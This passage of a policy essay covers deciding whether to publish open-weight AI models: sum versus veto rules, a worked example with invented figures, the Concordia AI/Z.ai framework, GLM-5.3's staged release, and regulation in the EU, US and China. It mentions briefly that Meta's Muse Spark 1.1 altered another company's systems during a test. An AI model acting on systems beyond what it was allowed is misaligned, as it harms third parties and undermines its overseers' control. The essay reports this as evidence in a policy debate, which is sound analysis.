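Much of the money for measuring benefits comes from organisations that gain from open models. Nagle (2025) discloses in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* that Meta commissioned a review of the economic effects from the Linux Foundation's research arm. Nagle is the foundation's chief economist. OpenRouter earns money when developers switch between models, and its 2025 study had co-authors from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. These interests don't make the results wrong. Nagle and Yue,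 for example, found that open models had saved fairly little so far, which is not the result an advocate would have wanted.

Better evidence wouldn't be especially hard to get for some of these uses. A hospital could give some wards a local open-weight model, others a closed model under contract, and others no AI, then compare the time per letter, the number of serious errors and the full cost. That would provide all three baselines. For activists at risk, a trusted organisation could collect anonymous accounts of what they had done with a local model that they wouldn't have dared to do with a closed one.

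## How do findings on separate uses become one release decision?

Suppose a developer has good evidence that its new model would save hospitals time, barely help voice-cloning gangs, and make attacks on unpatched software much easier. The developer has only one set of weights to publish or hold back, so someone has to combine these findings into one decision, and the rule they use can matter as much as the evidence.

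### Sums, vetoes and changes to the release

The simplest rule is to add up the expected benefits and harms of every use and release the model if the total is positive. This uses all the findings, but the assessor has to express them in one unit, and a rare disaster adds little to the total once multiplied by its small probability. A sum also lets one group's gains offset another group's losses, which human rights due diligence doesn't allow.

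Under a veto rule, the developer limits how much the model may add to each of a few grave harms. If the model would exceed any limit, the developer doesn't publish it, whatever its benefits elsewhere. The limits have to apply to outcomes, such as deaths or wrongful detentions. If they applied to uses, a developer whose model failed on "cyber" could split that label into ten narrower uses, each just under the limit, and judging use by use makes such splitting easier.

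The developer can also change the model, or change who gets it, and assess it again. The example below uses only invented numbers to show how these approaches can lead to different decisions. The numbers are yearly effects compared with withholding the model, with a mass-casualty attack assumed to cost $1 trillion.

| Option | Benefits | Fraud and intrusion | Added chance of a mass-casualty attack | Expected loss from such attacks | Net | Added wrongful detentions |
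|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish unchanged | $80m | −$30m | 3 in a million | −$3m | $47m | 12 |
| Publish a version trained without dangerous biology texts | $70m | −$30m | 0.5 in a million | −$0.5m | $39.5m | 12 |
| Vetted users only | $25m | −$4m | 0.1 in a million | −$0.1m | $20.9m | 0 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who only adds up the money publishes the model unchanged. A developer who refuses to add more than one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack can't do that, but can publish the filtered version and keep most of the benefit. If the same developer also refuses to add more than five wrongful detentions a year, only vetted access and withholding are left, because removing biology texts doesn't stop a police force from sorting posts about protests. A developer who applied these limits to the original model, without considering any changes, would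 withhold it and lose all the benefit.

The net column leaves out the detentions because they have no obvious price. If each one is valued at less than about $2.2 million, publishing unchanged still has the better total, and above that vetted access does. Somebody has to choose that value, and readers can easily miss the choice when they see only a total. A veto at least makes the value judgement visible, so other people can dispute it.

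Neither rule works well with bad estimates, and nobody can currently estimate the chance of an attack to within a factor of ten. If that chance is ten times higher than estimated for both published versions, the net gain from publishing the model unchanged falls to $20 million, and the filtered version also exceeds the limit.

The most sensible procedure is probably to set a few vetoes for grave and irreversible harms, look for changes that satisfy them, and use the sum to choose among whatever options remain. Which changes are worth trying depends on the use:

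| Change | Harm it reduces | Harm it barely affects | Benefit it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Help with biological weapons | Hacking, surveillance | Some biology research |
| Delay the weights | Attacks on software that people can repair in time | Sexual images, propaganda | A few weeks of use |
| Restrict downloads to vetted users | Most misuse, until somebody leaks the weights | Misuse by approved users | Private use by people who can't identify themselves |

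### Uses that nobody has listed

A common and correct objection is that no one can list every use of a general-purpose model, so any sum or set of vetoes will be incomplete. But a release decision depends mostly on the gravest and most common uses, and people can list those. Roleplay and programming alone made up about two-thirds of open-weight traffic on OpenRouter in late 2025. For grave harms, it helps to start from outcomes, because there are countless ways to misuse a model but far fewer outcomes as bad as mass deaths, a long power cut or the imprisonment of a government's critics.

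An assessor can also work out how large the unlisted harms would have to be to change the decision. In the example, for vetted access to have the better total, unlisted harms would have to cost about $26 million a year more with open publication. The developer can then consider whether that is plausible, given that there are unlisted benefits too. This calculation doesn't help with an unlisted catastrophe, which is one reason to leave a margin below every limit.

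The list of uses also has to be specific, because a category as broad as "AI and biology" can cover different kinds of model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two reports on AI and biological misuse. The US National Academies of Sciences looked mainly at specialised design tools, while RAND looked mainly at general language models. Both found that creating a biological threat still took substantial expertise, but RAND's report was much more urgent in tone. Someone deciding whether to publish a chatbot's weights could draw the wrong lesson from the report on design tools.

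### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The fullest published procedure for open-weight releases is the framework that Tse and colleagues produced in November 2026 for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. A developer considers four dimensions together:

| Dimension | What the developer considers | How publishing the weights changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight | People run it in settings the developer never sees |
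| Threat source | Who or what could set off the harm | Amateurs and well-funded teams all get the model at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without its safeguards | The relevant measure is the most a skilled team could get out of it |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders get the model too |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. This threshold has an advantage over a fixed test score because it accounts for changes in defences. If defences improve, a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could be acceptable next year. But resilience varies among the people and organisations a release affects. A large bank and a rural clinic are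 exposed to the same model on the same day, and the clinic is much less able to absorb an attack.

The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from modified versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms reduce it | Releases in stages, vets users, allows access for specific uses, or offers an API while it decides about the weights |
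| Red | The model crosses a red line in at least one area | Suspends or postpones the release |

The framework combines all three approaches. Crossing a red line rules out release, falling in the yellow zone means changing the release, and developers also weigh added risk against added benefit. However, Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the four dimensions and call instead for a "holistic judgment". They accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. That may be realistic, but it also gives a company that wants to release its model a lot of leeway to rate it green.

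The red lines come from a companion framework and cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over AI. They don't cover sexual image abuse or the surveillance of protesters. Leaving out image abuse is understandable in a framework for frontier general-purpose models, since older image models do most of that harm, but the surveillance omission is harder to defend because sorting posts is an ordinary skill for a text model. A developer could follow the framework carefully and place its model in the green zone without doing any of the human rights work.

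### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai gave people access in this order:

1. On 14 August 2026 it announced the model, published its test scores and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.
2. Broader access followed, including through an API. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai kept sensitive attack-building features for vetted partners and added safeguards to reject malicious requests.
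3. On 28 August it published the weights on Hugging Face.

Z.ai says in its model card, the document that accompanies the weights, that cyber ability grew "faster than we expected" as the company extended the later stages of training. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, so the surprise may have been how much better the model also became at exploiting them. Z.ai reports the largest gains in exploitation.

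Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, so he isn't neutral, but a public delay sets a precedent that other labs can be asked to follow.

The delay's benefit is less clear. Two weeks gave the partners time to look for flaws and report them, but many organisations take longer to install a fix. The restrictions on building attacks also stopped having any effect on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting registration rules for OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable cyber models.

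Government testers didn't publish their results in time to affect the decision. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 had taken 22 days from that model's release. Three weeks is quick for this kind of work, but a finding of serious danger would have come too late to prevent the release. Hugging Face has since listed about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

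Under the framework, full publication belongs in the green zone, where the risk from modified versions must also be broadly acceptable. Z.ai may have had evidence that it was, but the model card reports the model's capabilities without any results from tests with its safeguards removed. A staged release of open weights mainly lets the developer learn more before the last stage. It reduces risk only if the developer is prepared to cancel that stage when the results are bad.

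### Tiers, evidence and specific capabilities

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers could still release most models openly, but would need credible evidence that the risks are controllable before releasing the most capable ones. A model above the safety threshold that has clear scientific value could go only to approved researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, a closed environment for running experiments without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

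A sandbox would suit a social scientist who wants to study a model's answers, but not the hospitals and activists who need a private copy. Leaks are also a greater risk with approved model downloads than with medical databases, because a single leak gives everyone a working model. Meta lost control of the original LLaMA in roughly this way.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2024 plan put the burden of proof on the government. It would collect evidence about open-weight models, evaluate it against indicators of specific risks, and act if the evidence justified it, possibly by restricting access to weights. Until then, developers could keep publishing weights. This protects the benefits of models that turn out to be harmless, but the government can only act on future releases. CAISI's tests are close to the evidence collection and evaluation that the plan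 intended.

The two proposals differ most over models whose risk is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues would withhold such a model, while the American plan would allow its release. The choice should probably depend on the use. Waiting for evidence of harm before restricting a model is reasonable for phishing, where each case does limited damage and defenders can adapt, but it is a poor policy for biological attacks, where the first clear evidence could be an attack.

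A narrower option is to regulate specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models. The law would name an ability, such as building working attacks on widely used software, and require developers to remove it, withhold it or restrict who can use it. Everything else in the model could remain open. Tse and colleagues describe early work on training selected capabilities into separate modules that a developer can leave out at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. The capability must also be separable from the rest of the model, which is as much a problem for hacking here as it is when developers filter training data. It is a problem for surveillance too, where it makes more sense to regulate the police, because the skill that lets a model sort protest posts for them also lets it sort a charity's letters.

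### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most detailed duties. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply some of the technical documentation that others do. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and keep them secure, whether or not they publish the weights.

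A voluntary Code of Practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that, for open-weight models, the code emphasizes safeguards before release and warning later users about risks. Someone who modifies a model can also become its legal provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule covers a company that retrains a model extensively, but it will be hard to apply to an anonymous account on a hosting site. The Act has no rule for combining findings on separate uses, so the developer still has to make that judgement.

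American federal policy requires much less. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

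Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the August framework implementing the order covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. On the day officials presented the framework, the administration told leading companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. CAISI has still tested Chinese open-weight models after their release. Xinhua reports that open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities reach a breakthrough.

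Under this exemption, the government checks models that developers could still fix or withdraw, but not those that nobody can recall. One argument for the exemption is that open-weight models trail closed ones, so the government will usually have seen similar abilities some months earlier. But tests of a closed model don't show what people can do with an open model once they have removed its safeguards.

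Congress was considering bills with different aims. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) covers a separate bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Any licensing system could also be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and argues that a licensing law should include protections for speech either way.

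China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services companies offer to the public, whether the underlying model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues say the rules are mostly about content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules don't set a test that a model must pass before its developer publishes the weights. A national standards committee has also called on developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and explain the risks to people who download models, but this is only guidance.

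The written rules understate the government's power, though. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing could stop a release by legal or other means, and evidently chose not to stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and control. Webster concludes that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance them, and thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could change its mind about allowing releases.

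### Who wants wide release, and who wants caution

Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned for open models in the summer of 2026, when some American officials were suggesting restrictions on Chinese ones. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and start-ups save money by building on open models. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, Bolt (2026) accuses the large AI companies of using regulation to hold back open competitors. His article is partisan opinion, but the companies he criticises would gain from such regulation.

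Webster explains that Chinese developers release open models because doing so brings them attention, investors and talent, and because a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many users themselves. In response to these releases, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls for a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. If those conditions included worst-case tests and a published assessment of the most dangerous uses, supporters of caution might accept the safe harbour too.

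Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a commercial interest, are also on the cautious side, but academics and think tanks without that interest have reached similar conclusions. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees that banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea, but he wants them to face the same review as closed ones. He cites Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same testing.

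Before deciding whether to release an open-weight model, reviewers can test a modified copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base the decision on that result. This is the better reply to opponents who say that review is pointless because people can strip out the model's safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, but this is weak because only the company behind a closed model can respond when that happens.

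Enforcement is the harder problem. If a model fails its review, a ban might stop only law-abiding users, while everyone else downloads a copy from abroad. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. Khawam (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026) similarly argues that controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. MacCarthy concedes that American law can't reach foreign servers and companies, and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation.

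How well such a ban would work depends on the model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick, a German news site, says it needs at least 217 GB to run, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Many would-be attackers would have to rent servers from a company that could refuse them, at least until someone makes a smaller model that is just as good. The same ban would do very little to protect the women and children whose pictures people alter with a small, old model like Stable Diffusion 1.5.
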